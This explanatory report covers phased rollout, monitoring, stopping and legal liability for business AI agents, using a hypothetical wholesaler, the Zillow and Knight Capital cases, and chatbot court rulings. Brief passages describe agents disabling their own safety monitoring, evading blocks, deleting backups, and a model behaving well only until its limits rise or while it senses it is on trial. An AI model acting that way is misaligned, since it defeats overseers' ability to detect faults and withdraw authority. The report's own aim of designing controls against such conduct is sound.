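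Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that researchers studying airliners in the 1990s had already concluded that confidence in very low accident rates has to come partly from evidence other than safe operation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that most established methods for getting that other evidence don't work for machine learning, so the operating record matters more, even though it isn't enough on its own. The refund agent is easier to assess than a car because the wholesaler can test the agent's payment limit directly.

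One response is to let exposure grow with the evidence, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes each stage of deployment as depending on a cautious estimate of the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. The limited period matters because, after 3,000 clean refunds, a serious-error rate of just under 0.1% is still plausible. At that rate, the next 300 refunds would bring an average of 0.3 serious errors, and the next 24,000 would bring 24. The same record may therefore be enough to justify another week at a slightly higher limit but not a year.

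### Gates for the refund agent

A stage gate is a set of conditions that an AI system must meet before it gets more authority. The conditions are fixed before the trial begins because, by the end, several people usually want the system to pass.

At the wholesaler, the oversight committee decides whether to extend the agent's authority. The head of customer service owns the agent, so she presents the results but doesn't vote. Her team counts the errors, so the outside accountant rechecks a sample.

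| Move | Evidence required | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From shadow mode to proposals | At most 12 wrong decisions on 1,000 claims | 15 days |
| From proposals to small limits | No serious error in 3,000 drafts, and clerks catch at least 80 of 100 planted false claims | 46 days |
| From small limits to full limits | At most 12 wrong refunds among 1,000 paid, no serious error, and a successful test of switching the agent off | 60 days of payments, then 30 days for late complaints |

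The pass mark of 12 comes from the 2% error rate behind the $250 limit. Twelve errors in 1,000 is 1.2%, but an agent with a higher true error rate could score that well by chance. Twelve is the highest count that still gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about four times in five, while one with a rate of 2% would pass about once in 25. In shadow mode, a second clerk should decide each claim without seeing the other answers, so that errors are counted properly. This costs about $4,000 at $4 a claim.

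The planted claims test the clerks, who will still decide everything above the agent's limit. Planting three a day for 33 working days gives about 100.

Going back a stage should be easier than going forward. Any serious error sends the agent back to proposals the same day, and the head of customer service can order this alone. For ordinary errors, the wholesaler could check 200 of the agent's refunds at random each month and send the agent back if more than seven are wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate would exceed that limit by chance in about one month in 20, while one whose rate had risen to 5% would exceed it in about four months in five. Once sent back, the agent has to pass the gate again on new decisions.

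The whole process takes about five months. If clerks handled every claim in that time, it would cost roughly $40,000 more than letting the agent start at once. An agent that wrongly pays 5% of claims instead of 2% loses an extra $43,000 a year. The trial is therefore worth its cost only if there is a fair chance that the agent is that bad. The committee could reasonably drop the requirement for 3,000 clean drafts, since the daily limit already caps the damage from a runaway error. It should keep the requirement for an agent whose limit is much higher or whose mistakes don't show up as payments.

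### Does a good early record predict a good later one?

The argument for phased rollout rests on five premises:

1. The cases an agent meets early resemble those it will meet later.
2. Its errors come to light before the next stage begins.
3. The system stays the same from one stage to the next.
4. It behaves the same way when more is at stake.
5. The company can take the authority back.

None of these five conditions holds automatically, but if all of them do, an agent makes most of its mistakes while they do little damage, and a good record is evidence of how it will perform later.

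Companies tend to break the first premise deliberately by starting with easy cases. Long-standing customers probably send fewer false claims than new ones, so a 1% error rate among them may not last once the agent serves everyone. A trial that runs from January to May also misses the December rush. The wholesaler could give the agent a random sample of all claims instead, but it would lose the protection of starting where mistakes are least likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far an old record can count in new conditions, again for self-driving cars. In its example, assessors start 80% confident that a car is safe enough. After 200 clean test scenarios in the new conditions, a cautious calculation raises this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing.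 The new conditions in this example were milder than the old ones, so a company that moves its agent to harder cases should expect even less help from the old record.

The system, or how the business uses its records, may also change during the rollout. A vendor can replace the underlying model, so the wholesaler's charter ends an approval when that happens. If the warehouse starts using refund records to decide which suppliers to drop, the agent's past mistakes in those records can affect those decisions too.

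Few customers would bother to fake a photograph for $60, but more would for $1,000, so an agent can have an excellent record on small claims without ever having faced a skilled fraudster. The agent might also behave differently if it can detect that it is on trial. A model that behaved well until its limits rose would pass every gate, and reviewers could not identify the problem from its early record. Raising the limits in small steps helps with fraud, because the first forged claims will then cost less. It does little against a model that waits for the largest limit before misbehaving, so the company has to be able to survive misuse of that limit.

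### Zillow's house-buying business

Phased rollout assumes that errors will show up in time to act on them and that authority can be taken back. Both assumptions failed at Zillow, an American property website whose Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. The business depended on price forecasts regardless of who had the final say on each offer, so the case is evidence about slow feedback rather than about AI agents in particular.

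Zillow Group (2021) told investors when it closed the business that it had needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Its public target was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, but in the second quarter of 2021 it was 5.76 points above break-even. On the *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* in August (Zillow Group, 2021), managers acknowledged that the results were outside the target range and said they expected them to return to normal as house price growth slowed. Meanwhile, they had been making stronger offers to sellers, and the business kept growing.

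Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and sold 2,086, according to Inman's *Zillow rakes in $1.3B revenue in second quarter but sees profits slip* (2021). In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032, more than three purchases for each sale, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The latest sales reflected prices Zillow had forecast months earlier, so by the time it learned that its newer forecasts were too high, it owned thousands of homes bought based on those forecasts. It expected to be 5 to 7 points below breaking even in the fourth quarter.

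Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2021, reports that the company wrote down its stock of homes by $407.9 million that year because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax, and closing Zillow Offers meant cutting about a quarter of the company's workforce.

A stage gate that enforced the 2-point target in both directions would have stopped the growth by August. Zillow seems to have treated the favourable miss as a problem that would fix itself. But a forecast 5.76 points too low is as inaccurate as one 5.76 points too high, and unexpected profits can be an early warning. Similarly, if the wholesaler's refund bill suddenly fell by half, the agent might be refusing valid claims.

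A gate would have left Zillow with fewer homes when its forecasts failed, but it would not have made the forecasts right. Zillow also blamed the pandemic, labour shortages and an unprecedented housing market. Slower growth would have delayed reaching the large scale that the company believed it needed to be consistently profitable.

Taking authority back was also slow. Zillow stopped signing new contracts on 18 October 2021, blaming a backlog of renovations, and decided on 2 November to close the business. But it had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to. At the end of December it was still committed to buying $108.7 million of homes, and it expected the closure to last into the second half of 2022.

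The wholesaler has a milder version of both problems with its ordering agent. The wholesaler learns within days whether it bought too much fish, but a surplus of napkins may take months to show. So besides counting clean orders, the committee should cap the value of unsold stock that the agent has ordered, so that purchases can't run far ahead of results. The committee can suspend the refund agent in a minute, but 66 claims a day will pile up if the company has already dismissed the clerks who used to handle them.

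### When authority grows without a decision

An agent can also gradually gain authority without passing a gate. If a clerk approves 400 good refund drafts in a row and then starts approving new ones without reading them, the agent is deciding refunds while the committee's records still list it at the proposals stage.

The best data on how people loosen control over time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code published in February. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

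Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who had a bad experience early on may never have reached 750 sessions.

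Even if Anthropic is right about programmers, a refund desk is different. As Anthropic points out, programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but a wrongly paid refund looks just like a correct one. A clerk who stops approving refunds and watches them instead might see no sign of a mistake.

Drift may reflect a clerk's correct judgment that the agent is good at simple claims, but nobody chose the new level of authority, set a limit for it or decided what would reverse it. The wholesaler can detect drift by comparing each agent's official stage with what clerks do in practice. If clerks approve most drafts within two seconds, the committee should either restore real review or put the agent through the next gate. Clerks shouldn't be able to switch on automatic approval themselves.

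Experienced users delegate some decisions more than others. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), examined about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users whom Claude rated as experts at the task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with about five for novices. The split between what and how suggests another way for the wholesaler to divide authority, with the agent choosing how to investigate a claim and people deciding what counts as a valid one.

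### How far should authority extend?

Gates provide a way to extend an agent's authority, but they don't determine how far to extend it. In a February study, Anthropic argues that AI models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that earlier models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

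If this is right, excessive caution has a real downside. But Anthropic sells the product, and it used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded. The longest stretches also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. More importantly, a higher success rate is evidence about common failures and can't show that an agent will avoid a 1 in 100,000 error, the kind that should worry a company most when it removes a limit.

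*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite position on where to stop. It ranks AI systems in five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which steps to take and when, but developers decide which functions exist. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Developers can block a dangerous action at the first four levels because they control the code, but an agent that writes its own code could take a dangerous action that nobody foresaw.

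Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms in the final step to full autonomy. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help people understand human intelligence, make up for human error or, in a very advanced system, help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should remain under some human control.

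The paper reviews arguments and product claims but doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. It also defines full autonomy inconsistently, as running code "beyond predefined constraints" in one place and as creating and running any new code in the table of levels. Under the table's definition, ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous, and the claim that they bring no clear benefit is hard to defend. The argument is much stronger under the stricter definition, which excludes a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The missile example also depends on people having independent information, which many reviewers lack.

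Under the stricter definition, the two positions are compatible. An agent can deserve more authority than it has now without ever deserving authority that nobody can limit or withdraw. The wholesaler might one day raise the agent's refund limit from $250 to $1,000 because of its good record, but no record would justify letting the agent rewrite the program that enforces the limit.

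## Monitoring, stopping and reversing an AI system's actions

To take authority back from an AI system, a company has to notice a fault, pause the system, withdraw its credentials and undo what it did. Each of these steps can fail while the others work. Suppose the wholesaler's refund agent starts paying false claims on a Saturday night. If nobody looks at the payments until Monday, nobody will know to switch the agent off on Sunday. Even if someone does switch it off on Sunday, the restaurants will still have the money it has already sent.

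| Power | What it needs | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Logs the agent can't alter, and alarms tied to a set response | The agent carries on |
| Pausing the system | A named person able to act at any hour, and a plan for half-finished work | Other copies of the agent may still run, and its credentials still work |
| Withdrawing credentials | A list of every credential, and services that cancel them at once | Payments and orders already sent stand |
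| Undoing actions | Backups outside the agent's reach, and often another party's consent | Other people may already have acted on the mistake |

The loss from a fault is roughly:

rate of loss × (time to notice + time to stop) − amount recovered

Without the daily limit, the fault that pays $250 ten times a minute would cost the wholesaler $50,000 if an employee took 15 minutes to notice it and another five to reach the switch. People react too slowly to contain such faults, so monitoring is most useful for faults slow enough to stay within the limits.

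Much of the public debate is about "kill switches". In July, the Bank of England was exploring them for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, as Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, considers the term misleading and recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning, fast intervention and detailed logs. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, argues for containment instead. A kill switch can pause a system or cut off its credentials, but it can't detect a fault or recover money.

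### Logs and alarms

An agent can produce far more records than anyone can read, so IMDA recommends giving priority to high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes. It also wants companies to ensure that nobody can delete the record of a failure. At the wholesaler, the payment and warehouse programs, not the agent, should write the log and send a copy to an account for which the agent has no credential. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is a good reason to keep monitoring outside an agent's authority. An alarm should also go off if the log stops arriving, because a broken monitor could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of activity.

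Each alert needs a response chosen in advance. IMDA suggests that low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has looked into them. For example, if the refund agent tries to open the payroll, software should pause it immediately.

Slow faults are harder to catch. False claims of $1,050 a day, just within the daily limit, would add about 17 refunds of $60 to the usual 66. A daily alarm set at 83 refunds would often be false, because that many will occur by chance several times a year. Over a week, though, the agent would pay about 584 refunds instead of 462. If claims arrive independently, an alarm set at 530 a week would almost certainly catch the fault, and would go off by chance less than once in ten years. The wholesaler would lose about $7,350 before the alarm, compared with $31,500 if the fault ran for a month. The December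 rush would probably set off the alarm too, so the wholesaler should respond by checking a sample of that week's refunds rather than stopping the agent.

Someone must also be available to respond. Office hours cover about 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so most faults in an agent that runs all the time will begin when nobody is at work. The charter lets the IT employee on duty suspend a system without anyone else's approval, but that only helps if somebody is on duty, has a deputy and has practised suspending the system. If the wholesaler can't arrange this, the agent should pay refunds only during office hours.

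### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program ran out of control for 45 minutes. The program followed fixed rules and involved no AI agent, but all four powers failed. The main source is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

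Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a function that counted the shares traded, so that it stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that function elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

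In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. On 1 August, events went as follows:

- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system emailed staff error messages that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
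- When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received or sold.
- Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and couldn't block orders. It also fell behind as trading volume rose.
- While orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse.

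By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but no software connected the limit to the router. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within a second. Even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate it would have lost about $7 million on $100 million. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

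The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. That check would have cost less than any limit, but it would have prevented only this kind of mistake, whereas an enforced limit on total exposure works whatever the cause.

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The wholesaler should tell its staff to stop the agent first and diagnose the fault afterwards. Staff shouldn't go back to an earlier version instead of stopping the agent, because that is another change to a system they don't yet understand.

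### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) applies the rule to firms that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that provide such access to customers. In outline, a firm must:

- block orders that would take it or a customer over a preset total, and orders that look wrong in price or size or seem to be duplicates;
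- apply these controls before the trade and, with limited exceptions, keep them under its own direct and exclusive control, as FINRA's *Market Access* explains;
- let only authorised people and accounts trade, and send reports of trades to its surveillance staff immediately, in the wording reproduced by LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*;
- review the controls at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply.

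Knight paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule is still in force, and firms still break it. FINRA supervises American brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* lists firms' current failings, including unreasonable capital limits and letting an exchange set a firm's limits without the firm's involvement. In an older edition, FINRA asked what controls firms had for misbehaving algorithms, giving kill switches as an example.

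The certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that its controls complied. The firm's first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The wholesaler's accountant could make the same mistake by confirming that the $250 refund limit works without checking whether the napkin program has a limit.

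An enforced limit on the total, under the company's own control, suits an AI agent well, but other parts of the rule are harder to transfer. Software can add up a broker's orders because they consist of prices and quantities. But an agent can commit the wholesaler by email or by editing a stock count, and a running total of payments would miss both. Knight's router would have stayed blocked, whereas an agent may look for a way around a block, as PocketOS discovered. A broker that blocks new orders can usually sell the shares it is left with, though perhaps at a loss, but if the wholesaler halts its agent halfway through a job, the unfinished work may be worth nothing.

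### Stopping halfway through linked orders

Suppose a hotel's purchasing manager approves a plan for the ordering agent to buy $6,000 of fresh fish from a supplier for Friday's banquet and then hire a refrigerated lorry from another firm for $900. The agent orders the fish. Then an alarm goes off because the agent has ordered napkins three times that morning, and the IT employee on duty suspends it. Nobody hires the lorry, so the fish spoils. The hotel loses $6,000 over a fault that might have cost a few hundred dollars in surplus napkins.

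Letting the agent finish would have meant risking $900 to save $6,000. That is worth doing if the agent has a more than 15% chance of booking the lorry correctly, and an agent whose fault affects only napkins would probably manage it. The calculation changes if an attacker may be controlling the agent, or if the fault affects fish too, because the agent might then order more fish instead of a lorry.

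It would be better to stop the agent and have someone else book the lorry. That requires a safe stopping state, meaning a condition in which the system can stay for as long as necessary without its unfinished work doing further harm. The wholesaler could design one like this:

1. List the sequences of linked actions and mark where each can stop safely. The agent can stop before it orders the fish, but not between the fish and the lorry.
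2. Put the steps that are easiest to cancel first. If the lorry firm allows free cancellation, the agent should book the lorry before it buys the fish.
3. Have the ordering program record which steps are complete, in a place the agent can't edit, so that a person can take over without relying on the agent's account.
4. When someone pauses the agent, block all new sequences and send the outstanding steps to a named person with a deadline. If the purchasing manager doesn't reply by three o'clock, an ordinary program books the lorry, because she has already approved the firm, the date and the price.
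5. Keep a harder stop that withdraws the agent's credentials at once, for a suspected attack or a fault in the payments themselves.

The wholesaler can do this only for its own systems. If the fish supplier also uses an agent, the supplier may keep packing fish after the wholesaler's agent has stopped. The two companies should therefore agree beforehand how and until when either can cancel an order.

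### When nobody can approve

IMDA's default of refusing an action when no approver can be reached also applies when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers.

Refusal is the right default when an approver doesn't respond, because silence doesn't show whether the action is sound. The problem that prevents a response, such as a network failure, may also have caused the strange request. If silence counted as consent, a fraudster could get a $5,000 credit by asking for it at three in the morning, and a faulty agent could get one through by sending the manager more requests than they could review. A refusal is also easier to reverse, since the manager can approve a refund the next day but can't recall one that the agent has sent.

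The lorry is consistent with this rule because the manager approved it along with the fish. The wholesaler should also get advance approval for other urgent work it can foresee, with the supplier, price and date fixed.

### Undoing mistakes and working by hand

For each type of action an agent can take, someone should write down how to reverse it, who must consent and how long reversal remains possible. Correcting a wrong stock count won't cancel napkins already ordered because of it, so the instructions should include checking every program that used the wrong figure.

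Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. Otherwise, one deletion can remove both the data and the backups, as it did at PocketOS. Restoring a full backup can also erase valid records. If the wholesaler restores last night's stock records to remove one bad entry, it loses the records of today's deliveries and sales. It should reverse single entries where it can, and restore a full backup only when it can't tell which entries are wrong.

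While the agent is off, people have to do its work. IMDA warns that they may no longer know how, especially if agents have taken over the entry-level tasks on which new staff normally learn. If a claim takes ten minutes by hand, the wholesaler's 66 daily claims need 11 hours of work. If its clerks can spare only five hours a day in total, they can handle 30 claims, and the backlog reaches 180 after five days. If they are out of practice and take 15 minutes per claim, they can handle only 20 a day, and the backlog reaches 230.

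IMDA advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to maintain those skills. The wholesaler could turn the refund agent off for one day every quarter, have clerks handle all the claims, and record how long the clerks take and how many claims they get wrong. New employees should take part, because they may never have done the job without the agent. The exercise would also show whether the off switch works.

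### Which changes reopen an approval

The wholesaler's charter already ends an approval when a system gets a new tool or a new model. IMDA's suggested triggers for a review also include changes in the business or its market, worse results, and new legal requirements. For the refund agent, the reviews could work like this:

| Change | Review | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in messages to customers | The owner reads 20 sample replies | Everything it did before |
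| A new rule on who gets a refund | The committee approves it after a test on past claims | Follow the old rule |
| A new tool | The committee approves it after a trial in shadow mode | Pay refunds without the tool |
| A new AI model | The new model goes through every stage gate | Run on the old model, or only draft if the old one is no longer available |
| A new market, such as hospitals | The committee checks a sample of hospital claims | Serve restaurants, while clerks handle the hospitals |
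| More wrong refunds than the monthly check allows | The owner finds the cause, and the agent passes the gate again | Draft only |

Review should become stricter as the possible harm increases. In IMDA's example, minor changes such as prompt refinements get a light review, model updates and changes in autonomy get a full one, and critical changes affecting high-stakes decisions lead to an immediate new risk assessment. Some prompt changes need more than a light review, however. Adding "be generous to loyal customers" changes one line, but it could cost the wholesaler more than a new model would. Knight's changes probably looked minor too, since it reused one flag and moved one function in code it had stopped using. The person classifying a change should ask what the agent could do afterwards that it couldn't do before. IT should also delete tools and credentials the agent no longer needs,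 so that a later change can't reactivate them.

After an incident, the committee should also reopen its approvals, both for the system that failed and for others. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend recovery exercise. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. If the wholesaler's ordering agent buys napkins three times in a morning, correcting only the agent would leave the older napkin program able to do the same thing. The committee should limit the company's total weekly spending on napkins, whichever program places the order.

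## Legal responsibility for an AI system's decisions

A payment limit can stop the wholesaler's refund agent from sending $900, but not from promising it. Suppose a café receives $900 of wine glasses with small chips in the bases. The wholesaler's policy is to give a 20% credit, or $180, for chipped but usable glasses. The agent instead writes that the café will get the full $900 back and should throw the glasses away. The café throws them away. The payment program then blocks the refund because it exceeds the agent's $250 limit, and a clerk offers $180.

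Contract law determines whether the promise binds the wholesaler. Other rules, mostly on negligence and misleading statements, determine whether the wholesaler must compensate people its agent has harmed. Company law determines whether its directors failed in their own duty to supervise. The answers vary by jurisdiction, and a company can easily be bound by its agent's promise even though its directors met their duty.

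### Can the agent bind the company?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another. Actual authority is what a business has permitted its agent to do. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the business said or did, that the agent may act for it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply apparent authority to customer service chatbots, since businesses give them a branded chat window and an official role.

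The $250 limit restricts only the refund agent's actual authority. The café has never seen the limit and can't look it up, so the limit doesn't make its belief that the agent has authority less reasonable. Likewise, a shop is bound by its manager's ordinary promises even if a private memo forbade them. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, but the wholesaler itself sends customers to this agent for refunds.

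The café's belief is reasonable partly because $900 is what it paid. A promise of $9,000 would have been hard to believe. Hinojosa describes a Reddit post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount, then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. A customer who works that hard for a discount probably suspects that the business never meant to offer it.

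Apparent authority may be the wrong label for software, which has no legal identity. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, treats an AI system as an instrument through which its user acts. On this view, a promise made through a wholesaler's AI system is the wholesaler's own, and a court would ask what a reasonable customer would take it to mean. The result would usually be the same as under apparent authority.

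American law also prevents the wholesaler from arguing that no person agreed to the refund. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act upholds contracts made by electronic agents even when no human knew about them. Nearly every state has adopted the act, which defines an electronic agent broadly enough to cover an ordinary ordering program. The act lets individuals undo some of their own typing mistakes but gives a business no such right for its program's mistakes.

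Courts may still refuse to enforce a deal that one side knew was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the winning side's programmer had known and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. This approach suits programs that follow fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent whose replies nobody wrote in advance.

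The café must also have given something in return, because English and American law don't usually enforce a promise of a gift. Throwing away usable glasses at the agent's request may be enough. If so, the café can claim the promised $900. If not, it may still claim for a careless false statement, and the court would normally try to put the café in the position it would have been in without the statement. If the chipped glasses were worth $500 to the café, that means $500 plus the $180 credit, for a total of $680.

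### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known chatbot ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a careless statement. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused to give the reduced fare.

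Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

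The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot had made a contract or had apparent authority. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, and a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons noted that its effect is confined to that case.

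The damages award is an example of the tribunal's loose analysis. The tribunal said it was putting Moffatt where he would have been without the false statement, and it accepted that he wouldn't have flown at the full fare. Yet it awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, which is what he would have saved if the statement had been true. Under that approach, the café might recover its $900 even without a contract.

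### Later rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, a higher court reached a similar conclusion about a German cosmetic treatment company, Aesthetify. Its chatbot had described the two doctors who run it as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. The consumer association that sued is Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct and rejected several defences:

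- The company said the chatbot worked autonomously. The court replied that the company had enough control over it, as it showed by easily stopping the false answers after the complaint.
- An outside firm had built the chatbot, but the company was responsible for that firm's work too.
- The company said customers know that AI makes mistakes. The court thought many people trust a computer's answers more than a person's, and doubted that the company would otherwise have installed a chatbot.

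The court left open whether a business is responsible for statements that a user provokes with leading questions. The case was about misleading advertising, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's promise creates a contract. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar U.S. decision by that month.

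In December 2025, by contrast, a Chinese court ruled in favor of a chatbot's provider. The general-purpose chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, because the provider hadn't used the chatbot to express any intention to pay and the user couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise. The provider had also displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, and the user had suffered no actual harm.

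The wholesaler's position is much closer to Aesthetify's. Few people would expect a general-purpose chatbot to negotiate compensation for its developer, but the refund agent exists to tell customers what the wholesaler will pay. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would therefore probably not help the wholesaler much.

The wholesaler can protect itself better by controlling what the agent promises. Software that searches messages for sums above $250 would miss a promise like "we'll refund the whole order". A safer design would have the agent submit each claim to the payment program first, then tell the customer only what the program has approved. The chat window could also state that a refund is final only once the customer receives a confirmation email. Publishing the $250 limit would give clearer notice but encourage dishonest customers to claim just under that amount.

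### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Suppose a diner falls ill because the ordering agent substituted a sauce containing peanuts. The diner has no contract with the wholesaler, so the claim would probably be for negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the wholesaler took reasonable care. Proof that software held every allergen substitution for a person's approval would help the wholesaler. A written approval rule that nobody enforced could hurt the wholesaler by showing that it knew of the danger.

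A California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make the company liable for everything the system does. The company can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, as DLA Piper explains.

The supplier of an AI system may be directly liable for its decisions, as well as the company that uses it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz of a case against the recruitment software supplier Workday. The court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The law firm also warns that care which seems reasonable now may look negligent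 once industry standards become established.

An agent can have its user's permission to log into a website but not the website owner's. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into Amazon accounts at the account holders' request, but Amazon hadn't authorised it. In March 2026, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent, and by June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, the wholesaler should check that a supplier allows automated buyers before giving the ordering agent a login to that supplier's website.

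### Directors' duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts strongly influence what directors must do. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors must set up a system that alerts them to problems and must respond to the "red flags" it reveals, according to the National Law Review. Shareholders who sue over a failure do so on the company's behalf.

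To hold directors liable, shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. NACD's *Board Oversight in 2020* describes this as directors having "utterly failed" to set up board-level reporting or "consciously failed" to monitor it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

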